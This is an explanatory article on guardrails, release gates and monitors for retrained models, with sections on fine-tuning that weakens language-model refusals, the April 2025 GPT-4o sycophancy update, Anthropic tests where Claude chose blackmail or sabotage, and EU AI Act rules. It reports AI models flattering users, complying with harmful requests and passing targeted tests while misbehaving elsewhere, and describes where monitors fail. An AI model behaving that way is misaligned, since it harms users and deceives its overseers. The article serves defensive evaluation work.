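# Behavioural guardrails for keeping retrained models within regulatory requirements

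## What a behavioural guardrail is and what it can check

A behavioural guardrail is a constraint on an AI model's outputs or actions, derived from a policy and enforced by a check. The policy may be a statute, a regulator's guidance or a company's rulebook. For example, a lender might bar its credit model from approving any loan above a legal ceiling. A hospital might require its triage model to flag a minimum share of patients who turn out to be seriously ill.

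Such constraints are harder to meet because most models change after release. Retraining here means any change, after a model's first release, to its learned parameters (the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds). It includes fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, and the routine refitting of a credit or medical model on the latest records. After each retraining, someone has to check whether the new model still complies with the rules.

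### Why a model that complied in March may fail in June

Owners retrain because a model fitted to a fixed dataset goes out of date. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the timing as a trade-off between the mistakes an old model increasingly makes over time and the cost of training a new one and the risks of deploying it. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, give other reasons. A growing business may find that its simple model can no longer capture the data it collects, or a company may replace a neural network with something cheaper and easier to interpret.

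If a model meets a requirement in March but fails it in June, the data, the model or the rule may have changed. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how engineers monitor deployed models, distinguishes several forms of it. In feature drift, the inputs change, as when a lender starts to attract younger applicants. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, as when borrowers with the same income and debts start to default more often. Feature drift may do no harm, but concept drift usually makes the model worse and is hard to detect because the change is not in the inputs.

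Retraining is the usual remedy for drift, but it can itself break compliance because the new parameters can change decisions about the same applicants.

Regulations also change. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, the European Union published its AI Act in July 2024, amended it in 2026 and will see it take full effect in 2028. Parliament adopted the amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that it mostly gave Brussels more time. Companies' obligations therefore changed that summer even if their models did not. Audits add a further delay. Ajarra and Basu note that a thorough audit can take several months because engineers, lawyers and compliance staff all have to take part. The model may no longer be in use by the time the auditors report.

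### Four places for the check

Engineers often use the word guardrail only for software that surrounds a running model. SE-ML's *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices, defines guardrails as mechanisms separate from the model that enforce constraints at runtime. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, use the word more broadly and include constraints that developers build in during training. For models that keep changing, it makes sense to broaden the term further to cover four stages: training, release, operation, and later monitoring.

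A constraint applied during training becomes part of what the training procedure optimises. For example, a developer may want to limit predictive churn, the share of cases on which the old and the retrained model give different decisions. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) showed that training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs is equivalent to training it under an explicit cap on churn. A developer who wants continuity can therefore include it in the training objective. However, this only makes the model tend to satisfy the constraint. Ramnauth and colleagues describe the guarantees of training-time methods for language models as statistical rather than formal, because the training examples cover only a sparse sample of the situations the model will encounter.

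A release gate is a test that a retrained model must pass before it replaces the model in use. The developer typically runs both models on the same held-back cases and compares the results. The comparison needs a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss of performance relative to a reference model that the test allows. If the current model detects 90% of cases of a disease and the margin is two percentage points, the candidate passes only if the evidence puts its detection rate above 88%. A measured 89% on 200 patients would not be enough, because a rate measured on so few people has an uncertainty of about four points either way.

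A check around the running model inspects each input before it reaches the model, or each output before it reaches the user. The check may be a few lines of code that compare a number with a limit, or a guard model, which is a separate model that judges whether inputs or outputs break a policy. SE-ML recommends several independent layers, so that a harmful outcome occurs only if all of them fail.

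Monitoring starts once the model is live and checks real cases as they arrive. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act provides for systematic monitoring after a product reaches the market. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, connect this provision to the effects of model updates. Leest and colleagues report that the correct outcome is often not known until long after the prediction. A lender, for example, learns only after months or years whether a borrower repays. Failures also tend to cluster in particular groups of cases, where an overall accuracy figure does not reveal them.

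### The runtime guardrail as a filter

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, who work at a company that sells guardrails, give a compact formal picture. A model *M* receives an input *x* and produces an output *y*. The guardrail *G* is a further function that the system applies to that output, so that the user receives

*y′* = *G*(*M*(*x*)).

*G* contains a policy function π, which takes an output and returns 1 to accept it or 0 to reject it. Two error rates describe how well π works: residual risk, the probability that it accepts a harmful output, and the false positive rate, the probability that it rejects a harmless one. Kuamr and colleagues argue that reducing residual risk always means losing good outputs or adding delay.

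Because π does not refer to the parameters of *M*, a developer can retrain or replace the model and leave the filter in place. A hard limit on loan size, for example, still holds for the new model. When π is itself a fallible judge, it gives less protection after retraining. Suppose a guard model misses 5% of violations, and the old language model produced one violation per 1,000 outputs. Users then saw five violations per 100,000 outputs. If the retrained model produces four violations per 1,000 outputs, users see twenty per 100,000, even though the filter has not changed. The guard model's miss rate may also rise if the new violations differ from the ones used to test it.

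Because π takes a single output as its argument, it also has no access to the other outputs the model gave that day or to what the previous model would have said.

### One decision and two thousand

A per-output rule is a requirement that holds or fails for a single output or action on its own, such as a ceiling on loan size or a stated reason with every refusal. A population property is a requirement that holds or fails only over many outputs, such as an error rate or a ratio of approval rates. The adverse impact ratio, a population property that matters in lending and hiring, is the favourable-outcome rate of a protected group divided by that of the comparison group. Some researchers use the difference between the two rates instead. Ajarra and Basu call its absolute value statistical parity, and Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory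 Algorithms*, note that American practice in employment, credit and housing typically uses the difference.

A lender might run its old and retrained models on the same 2,000 applicants, half from comparison group A and half from protected group B.

| | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A (of 1,000) | 600 | 640 |
| Approved in group B (of 1,000) | 570 | 550 |
| Total approved | 1,170 | 1,190 |
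| Difference in approval rates | 3 points | 9 points |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.95 | 0.86 |

A runtime filter passes all 2,000 decisions of both models, because every loan is under the ceiling and every refusal carries a reason. Total approvals rise by one percentage point, which would be hard to notice on a dashboard, but the gap between the groups has tripled. Whether 0.86 is lawful depends on the threshold that a regulator or court applies. The lender would presumably want to know about the wider gap, which no single file can show.

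Predictive churn doesn't show whether the ratio between the groups has changed either, because it measures how many people get a different decision, not who they are. At least 40 decisions in group A and 20 in group B must have flipped to produce the new totals, which is a churn of 3%. The same totals are also compatible with a churn of 82%, if the retrained model reshuffled almost everybody. A different retrained model could flip 60 decisions, 15 each way in each group, and leave the ratio at exactly 0.95. Churn is also not always bad. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) singles out "negative flips", the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and treats flips that correct an error as welcome. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that an update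 can improve overall performance and still flip individual predictions unpredictably.

The numbers in the table are invented, but changes of that size do occur. Hays and colleagues retrained standard credit, employment and mortgage models thousands of times, changing little except random elements of training, such as which records fell into the training set. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy almost always varied by less than 5%. These figures compare extremes, so a typical retraining would change the gap by much less. They also trained each model on at most 3,000 records and expect less variation at the scale of a real lender. Even so, the results show that stable accuracy is poor evidence of a stable approval gap.

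In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated an update to a model that ranks emergency patients by their risk of admission. The update added laboratory results, which only some patients have three hours after arrival. It improved prediction across 78,475 visits, and a list of the top 20% of patients by risk included more of those who were later admitted. However, the list included only 4.2% of admitted patients without laboratory results, compared with 18.8% under ordinary retraining on the old inputs. In data from a second hospital, the corresponding figures were 4.9% and 22.6%.

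The list has a fixed length, so patients with worrying laboratory values, who now score higher, push untested patients off it. Checking one patient's score cannot reveal the fault, because whether that patient makes the list depends on everyone else's score. The remedy was also a population-level constraint. Siddappa and colleagues reserved for untested patients the share of alerts those patients would have had under ordinary retraining, which recovered most or all of the loss with almost no loss for other patients.

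### Statistical consistency and how to test it

Statistical consistency here means that the old and retrained models agree on population properties within a stated margin. (In statistics textbooks, the term describes an estimator that converges on the true value as data accumulate.) For a property μ, the requirement is |μ(new) − μ(old)| ≤ ε, where the organisation sets ε before it looks at the results. If the margin is two points on the difference in approval rates, the lender's retrained model fails because it changed that difference by six points. Consistency is no substitute for the legal requirement, because a new model that agrees closely with an unlawful old model is also unlawful.

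A release gate is a natural place for this test because both models and all the cases are available there. If the 2,000 applicants are a sample of the lender's future customers, the six-point change is only an estimate, and its precision depends on churn. At the minimum churn of 3%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.5 points, so the change is clearly larger than sampling error would explain. At 82% churn the margin is about 8 points, and sampling error alone could explain the change. Low churn therefore makes an unstable ratio much easier to detect, though it does not guarantee a stable one.

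Ceross and Zhu study this kind of comparison in detail. Their audits run the updated model and a frozen copy of the original on the same fresh, labelled cases and compute each model's gap between groups in true-positive or false-positive rates. They then subtract the original model's absolute gap from the updated model's and average the result over successive reporting periods. A negative average means that updating narrowed the gap. Updating can narrow the gap by making the better-served group worse off, so Ceross and Zhu also want figures reported for each group.

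They also identify a bias that averaging over more periods does not remove. A model with no true gap between groups will still show a small one in any finite sample, and taking the absolute value makes that gap positive whichever group it favours. In their example, the frozen model treats both groups alike and the updated model has a true gap of five points. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, the measured increase is only about three points on average, because the frozen model's measured gap averages roughly two points. Averaging over ten periods cuts the scatter of the estimates to under a third, but they remain centred on about three points instead of five.

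How often an audit reaches a verdict, and how often that verdict is wrong, can depend heavily on the statistical method. In one simulated setting, Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 audits, each covering ten periods of 1,250 cases, against a margin of half a percentage point. With one standard method for building confidence intervals, 78 audits reached a correct verdict, 3 reached a wrong one, and the rest were inconclusive. A second standard method, applied to the same data and producing intervals of the same width, gave 376 correct verdicts and 43 wrong ones, 13 of which reported a reduction in disparity that had not happened. A gate with a very tight margin may therefore be inconclusive most of the time, and an organisation that chooses a method because it is more decisive will also get more false reassurance.

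### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Computer scientists worked out the limits of runtime checking long before language models had filters. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that observe the steps of one execution of a program and halt it when the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions. First, the policy must test each execution by itself, because the monitor observes only one. Second, no later step can repair a failure, because the monitor has no access to the future and must halt an execution that fails the test so far. Third, a failure must show up after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never act.

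A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property in the technical sense, meaning that it requires some definite bad thing never to happen. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A monitor with two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", can enforce it. Such a monitor cannot enforce "nobody waits forever for a resource", because any wait, however long, might still end. Setting a maximum waiting time makes the policy a safety property. Every policy that such a monitor enforces is a safety property, but some safety properties have no monitor that can enforce them.

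Some requirements apply to a system's executions as a group. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave a general theory of these requirements. An ordinary property is a set of permitted executions, and a system satisfies it if each of its executions belongs to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted *sets* of executions, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its executions is one of the permitted sets. Their example is the policy that "the mean response time over all executions is less than one second", under which the acceptability of a slow execution depends on how quick the others were. The adverse impact ratio has the same structure if each loan decision counts as one execution, because the ratio cannot be calculated from a single refusal.

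Clarkson and Schneider also conclude that removing some of a system's possible behaviours can never break an ordinary property but can break a hyperproperty. This applies to filters. The old credit model, for example, gave 600 approvals in group A and 570 in group B, a ratio of 0.95. If a filter that strikes out approvals without proof of income correctly removed 20 in group A and 60 in group B, the ratio would fall to 0.88. Enforcing a legitimate rule on each output would then have worsened the model's result on a requirement that compares groups, without any retraining.

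Runtime monitors can handle some population properties, depending on what counts as an execution. The ratio is a property of a single execution if that execution is the lender's whole stream of decisions, but not if it is a single loan decision. Clarkson and Schneider make the same distinction when they treat a bound on the mean response time *within* each execution as an ordinary property. Schneider's monitors can keep a record of past events, and Basin et al. (2012) give access rules that depend on a user's history as a standard example of what such monitors can enforce.

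Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the theory to AI agents, models that act through software tools. One of Ray's policies forbids an assistant to transfer more than a fixed total to any one recipient in a day. Each transfer may look acceptable on its own, but a guardrail can keep a running total for each recipient and day and block any transfer that would push it over the cap. The guarantee that the cap holds is exact as long as the facts it relies on are exact. For a policy against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, the guarantee comes with error rates, because only a fallible judge can decide whether a text contains personal data.

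Most guardrails for agents check only a short sequence of actions. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that runtime monitors give guarantees over one step or a few steps, and that a gap remains between checking single actions and making a whole task safe. Ramnauth and colleagues describe the same weakness in conversation, where each reply can be acceptable while the exchange as a whole gradually becomes harmful.

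Whether a monitor with a record can help with an approval ratio depends on how the requirement is worded. If the requirement is "The ratio ends up at 0.90 or above", the monitor has no definite point at which to act, since a poor ratio after 100 decisions may recover by the thousandth. If it is "No decision after the 500th may push the ratio below 0.90", the monitor can hold back the offending decision for review. A month-end target falls in between because it has a definite deadline, but the monitor cannot stop the deadline from arriving. Basin et al. distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those, like the end of the month, that it can only observe. Researchers have built monitors that enforce fairness over many decisions, but any such monitor must be able to change a person's outcome because of a group total, and an organisation may not want to allow that.

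When a model is retrained, the monitor's record has to show which version made each decision, because combining the versions' results can hide a problem with the new one. Suppose the lender's monitor keeps the same running count when the new model takes over, and each model decides 2,000 applications with the results in the table. The record then holds 1,240 approvals in group A and 1,120 in group B, out of 2,000 applications each. The ratio is 0.90, and the monitor raises no alarm, although the new model's own ratio is 0.86.

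## Language models whose safety behaviour changes after fine-tuning

Companies that want a language model for a particular job usually start from a general one. A bank that wants a chatbot for mortgage questions, for example, may take a model that already refuses dangerous requests and fine-tune it on 10,000 of its own questions and answers. Experiments since 2023 show that such fine-tuning can change the model's refusals a great deal, even when none of the training records concerns weapons or self-harm. The bank may not expect this change, and common safety tests measure it poorly.

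### How training on harmless data can change refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe fine-tuning on examples with three parts: a system prompt *s* (standing instructions to the model), a user's message *u*, and the response *a* that the developer wants. The training software calculates how probable the current model makes that response, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make it more probable. It works through the dataset in small batches, usually several times over. Each full pass is called an epoch. If θ stands for the original parameters and Δθ for the change to them, fine-tuning looks for the Δθ that minimises

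−Σ log *p*(*a* | *s*, *u*; θ + Δθ),

where the sum runs over all the examples. Many developers use a cheaper variant called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters frozen and trains small additional matrices. Methods of this kind typically train less than 1% of the total number of parameters.

The formula rewards the model for giving the bank's answers to the bank's questions and has no term for refusals, so any Δθ that produces those answers satisfies it. But the same parameters also produce the model's response to a request for a death threat, so that response may change too. Qi and colleagues suggest that it might get worse because the model partly forgets its earlier safety training, or because training it to be more helpful conflicts with its training to be harmless.

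"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" (Qi et al., 2023) describes fine-tuning Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on widely used collections of harmless instructions. The researchers tested both models with 330 harmful requests covering 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. Both models gave more harmful responses than before fine-tuning, although the increase was smaller than after training on harmful examples.

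Later work found that fine-tuning on very little data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples it complied with 67%, and after 5,000 examples with 68%. The researchers had done the safety training themselves, so a commercial model might keep more of its safety behaviour. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that screening the training data for toxic content does not prevent this problem, because harmless examples contain no toxic content.

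### How far a safety score moves by chance

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) at the National Research Council Canada studied how much such results depend on details that researchers rarely report. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They used two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, in versions without safety-related questions, and cut Alpaca to match Dolly's 14,624 pairs. Each run lasted five epochs, and they saved a copy of the model after each epoch. They repeated every run five times, changing only the random seed, which fixes random choices in training such as the order of the examples.

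They then gave every saved model 440 requests from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harm. Another language model judged whether each reply gave substantial help, and the harmfulness score is the share of requests that the tested model fulfilled. They ran the test at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next word, and at temperature 0.7, where word choice is partly random and the same request can produce different replies.

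Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score substantially for both models and both datasets, but the size of the increase varied with the random seed. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly, the score could be 73% or 82% depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Repeating the test on the same model also changed the score, more so for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When asked to insult Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model told the user to be ashamed on one attempt and wrote xenophobic abuse on another. Raising the temperature made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no visible effect on the Mistral models.

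Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on the same questions from both datasets, but with answers that Llama itself had written. The resulting model was only slightly more harmful than the original, and far less harmful than the model trained on the human-written answers. The damage therefore seems to come from the new content or format of the answers rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

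Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's online service, and the model's harmfulness score fell. They infer that OpenAI adds protections of its own, because the service's log mentioned a safety evaluation. A bank may therefore get a safer model by using a hosted service than by fine-tuning an open model, but it cannot see what the vendor did.

### How many repeats a release gate needs

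The variation between seeds matters most to a developer who wants to know whether a training recipe is safe, for instance because the company will retrain its chatbot every month. Five draws from a normal distribution typically span about 2.3 standard deviations, so a spread of nine points between five seeds implies a standard deviation of about four points. With one run of the old recipe and one of the new, the 95% margin of error on the difference is then about 11 points, so a measured rise of six points would be weak evidence that the recipes differ.

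Five runs of each recipe reduce the margin to about five points, and 30 runs reduce it to about two. These figures are based on the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues report, so most recipes would need fewer runs. The cost is modest for small models. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17 to $38 per run on GPT-4o-mini, so 30 runs would cost roughly $500 to $1,100. The cost may be prohibitive for large models, but they still want an estimate of the uncertainty whenever someone presents one model as safer than another.

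A gate that tests the exact parameters due for release needs fewer repeats, because the seed has already had its effect on them and only the replies still vary. With 440 fixed requests, that variation shifts the score from a single pass by at most about five points either way, and the average of five passes by about two. The result applies only to that model, so the developer has to test again after the next retraining, even if the data and settings stay the same. A developer who trains several candidates and picks the one with the best score should also retest it on fresh requests, since part of its lead is probably luck.

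### When the choice of test decides the result

Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance but does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, also at the National Research Council, fine-tuned four small open models on tasks with checkable answers. They then gave each model 1,840 harmful requests from four sources and used Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, to judge the replies. The table gives the percentage of replies judged unsafe, using the version of each model that performed best on each task.

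| Fine-tuned on | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| Maths word problems | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| Yes/no reading questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The smaller Llama model became less safe on every task, while the smaller Qwen model became much safer on three out of four. The two very high Qwen figures are misleading because models trained on multiple-choice questions had learned to answer with a single letter, and often did so in response to harmful requests. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend that testers also measure the coherence of replies, which they did by calculating how improbable the text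 was under another language model.

Measured safety also depends on which requests are used and which judge scores the replies. After training on maths problems, the larger Llama model was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a different set of harmful requests. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama model on Alpaca, the share of replies that Llama Guard rated harmful fell between the first and fifth epochs, while the share of requests that the SORRY-Bench judge rated as fulfilled rose. Both results may be correct, because a model can respond to a bad request without supplying anything dangerous.

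These results conflict less with the 2025 study than they appear to. Fraser and colleagues counted fulfilled requests and trained on general instructions. The smaller Llama, the only model both teams used, got worse in both studies. Still, an organisation cannot just look up whether harmless fine-tuning makes models less safe. It has to decide whether its policy forbids helping with certain requests or forbids harmful content in the reply, and then choose a judge that measures what the policy forbids.

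The same difficulty affects remedies. SafeLoRA adjusts the changes from fine-tuning to preserve the difference between the versions of a model with and without safety training. On the science questions with reasoning, it cut the smaller Llama model's unsafe replies from 10.8% to 6.0%, but accuracy fell from 55% to 46%. On the same task, it made the larger Qwen model less accurate and slightly less safe. An organisation may prefer to leave the model unchanged and add a guard model, although the single-letter replies show that fine-tuning can also cause the guard model to make mistakes.

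### Better pictures, weaker safety

A developer who checks only how well a retrained model does its job can miss changes in its safety behaviour. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) studied image generators, which companies routinely fine-tune to a customer's style or subject. They tested 11 methods for stopping Stable Diffusion, an open image model, from producing nudity, violence and similar content by fine-tuning the protected models on harmless captioned pictures.

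Image quality improved for all 11 models. The match between picture and prompt improved for ten and stayed the same for the other. But many of the models began to produce harmful images again when prompted for them. Alam and colleagues call this a silent failure because the update looks successful on the usual measures. A release gate based on those measures would have passed all 11.

Some methods lasted much better than others. RECE came first or close to it in most comparisons, while FMN and AdvUnlearn were usually near the bottom. For nine of the 11 methods, fine-tuning on non-English captions did more damage than fine-tuning on general English ones. A company that adapts its image model for the Arabic or Hindi market should therefore not rely on a safety test of the English version. The judges were again automated, but in a sample of 250 images their labels matched those of human annotators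 fairly well, missing about 11% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagging about 10% of the safe ones.

### Training that improves only the test

The natural response to a failed safety test is to train the model on similar cases until it passes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to do this with its Claude models. The test placed Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option in 22% of cases.

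Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 scenarios similar to those in the test, each with a response in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned the model on them. The misbehaviour rate on the test fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when they rewrote the responses so that the model also explained its ethical reasoning. However, training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

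A less direct approach, training the model on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice, worked better. It matched the best result on the original test with about a twenty-eighth of the training data and did better in the separate audit. The released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

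The evidence comes from one company's models and tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say that other developers may get different results. But once any developer trains on the cases in a release gate, or on close copies of them, a pass is no longer much evidence of how the model behaves in other cases. At least part of the test should be kept from the people who do the retraining.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

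A retrained model can pass a series of checks and still break its developer's written policy, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI finished releasing an update on 25 April 2025 that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

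The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in reinforcement learning. In this stage, which follows fine-tuning on written examples, the model produces responses, the reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Users tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

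Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The main warning came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

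None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. A filter on single replies would probably not have helped much, because the problem was how often the model flattered people. The A/B test looked at many conversations together, but it measured whether users were pleased, and sycophantic models are good at pleasing users.

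OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which softened the behaviour without retraining. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company could withdraw the update this quickly because it had kept the old model and ran the service itself. A developer whose customers have downloaded the model cannot withdraw it this way.

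OpenAI afterwards promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural or personality problems block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. This gives expert testers' views more weight, but it also makes release decisions depend more on judgement.

### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider under EU law

The EU AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, broadly the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential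 for large-scale harm).

The European Commission uses computing power as an indication of such a change. The modifier counts as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise.

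Very little fine-tuning comes near these amounts. Fraser and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 14,624 question-and-answer pairs for five epochs. Even if each pair contained 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about one ten-thousandth of the lower fixed threshold. Yet the fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful. The bank with the mortgage chatbot would not become a provider of the model either, however much the chatbot's refusals changed.

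Compute measures how much training took place, but the effect on behaviour depends heavily on what the training contained. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training on fifty times as many examples raised compliance with harmful requests by only one percentage point. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers and on human-written ones, using the same number of examples and the same procedure, and found very different effects on its safety.

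The European Commission chose a compute threshold because much of what a new provider must do concerns technical documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training data, and a modification that uses a lot of compute has probably used a lot of data. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties cover only the modification, and the threshold is high in order to spare most developers from them. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, and says that its approach may change. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

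The criterion does not apply to the original developer. According to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), further training by the original provider is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. After an update like the one to GPT-4o, OpenAI would therefore still be the provider of the same model, and its duties would continue, however much the model's behaviour had changed. Under a separate rule, described in CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), someone who turns an AI system into a high-risk one can become its new provider.

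Being classed as a provider has carried a financial risk since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

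A criterion based on behaviour would match the risk better than one based on compute, but it would be hard to apply. The larger Llama model that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on maths problems would count as safer under one set of requests and less safe under another, and a developer near the limit could change the result by choosing a different random seed. Compute is more practical because a developer can calculate it before training starts.

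## Written policies enforced by a separate guard model

A company that cannot count on its fine-tuned model to keep refusing the right requests can write its rules down as a policy and have a guard model enforce them. The bank with the mortgage chatbot could then keep its policy through every retraining, or update the policy without changing the chatbot on the day a regulator issues new guidance. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Poly-Guard* that fine-tuning a large model takes too much data, computing power and time to keep pace with changing policies, whereas a guard is small and easy to adapt.

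The arrangement works only if the guard classifies the retrained model's outputs as reliably as it classified the old model's, and if its decisions change when the written policy changes. Experiments since 2024 give reasons to doubt that either condition holds.

### From design documents to a working guard

*Policy-as-Prompt*, by Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) of the data-storage company Pure Storage, describes how to build such a guard from documents that software teams already write, such as product requirements, technical designs and source code. A language model picks out the sentences that state a security rule or a limit on data. It files each one under permitted inputs, forbidden inputs, permitted outputs or forbidden outputs, and another model checks the result. The software then attaches relevant examples from the same documents, producing a "policy tree" in which every rule links to its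 source. One rule for a human-resources assistant limits it to resolved cases from the HR case portal, and another flags any generated article that contains employee identifiers.

The next step turns the tree into prompts. Each rule becomes an instruction with compliant and non-compliant examples, and a template prompts a language model to apply these instructions in the role of a compliance analyst. Inputs and outputs have separate prompts. The model returns a classification and a short reason in a fixed format, and ordinary code then allows the item, blocks it or raises an alert. For example, if an employee types a home address, the guard blocks the message because it contains personal data. Unlike a policy translated into logic, the policy remains ordinary text that a model interprets each time.

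Security engineers review the prompts before anyone uses them and can approve them, ask for changes, or reject them. If they reject the prompts, the team has to correct the source documents and generate the prompts again. The system also keeps an audit log so that a reviewer can trace a decision to a rule and the rule to a document.

Kholkar and Ahuja tested the method on two of their company's internal applications, the HR assistant and a tool for security analysts, using policies that engineers had written as the reference. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53% of the reference rules for the HR assistant and 19% of those for the security tool. No other model found more than 18% for either. A rule missed during extraction reaches the guard only if an engineer notices the gap. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would presumably find more.

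Kholkar and Ahuja then tested the finished prompts on 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each application. GPT-4o classified between 68% and 73% of them correctly, and a model with one billion parameters classified between 32% and 42% correctly. They consider GPT-4o's accuracy useful for a first line of defence that denies by default. However, the system lets through whatever the model classifies as permitted, so some mistakes admit forbidden requests, and overall accuracy doesn't show how many. With 100 cases, the 73% figure is also uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

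As future work, they suggest regenerating the policy whenever the design documents or the code change significantly, and running regression tests before the new version replaces the old one, which would amount to a release gate for the guard.

### Guards with a fixed list of harms

Some guard models take a written policy as input, but many do not. Meta trained Llama Guard 3, for example, to recognise 14 categories of harm, and its input has no place for a company's own rule about mortgage advice. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard was given Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and classified 90% of a sample of edits correctly, compared with 86% for the standard version of the model.

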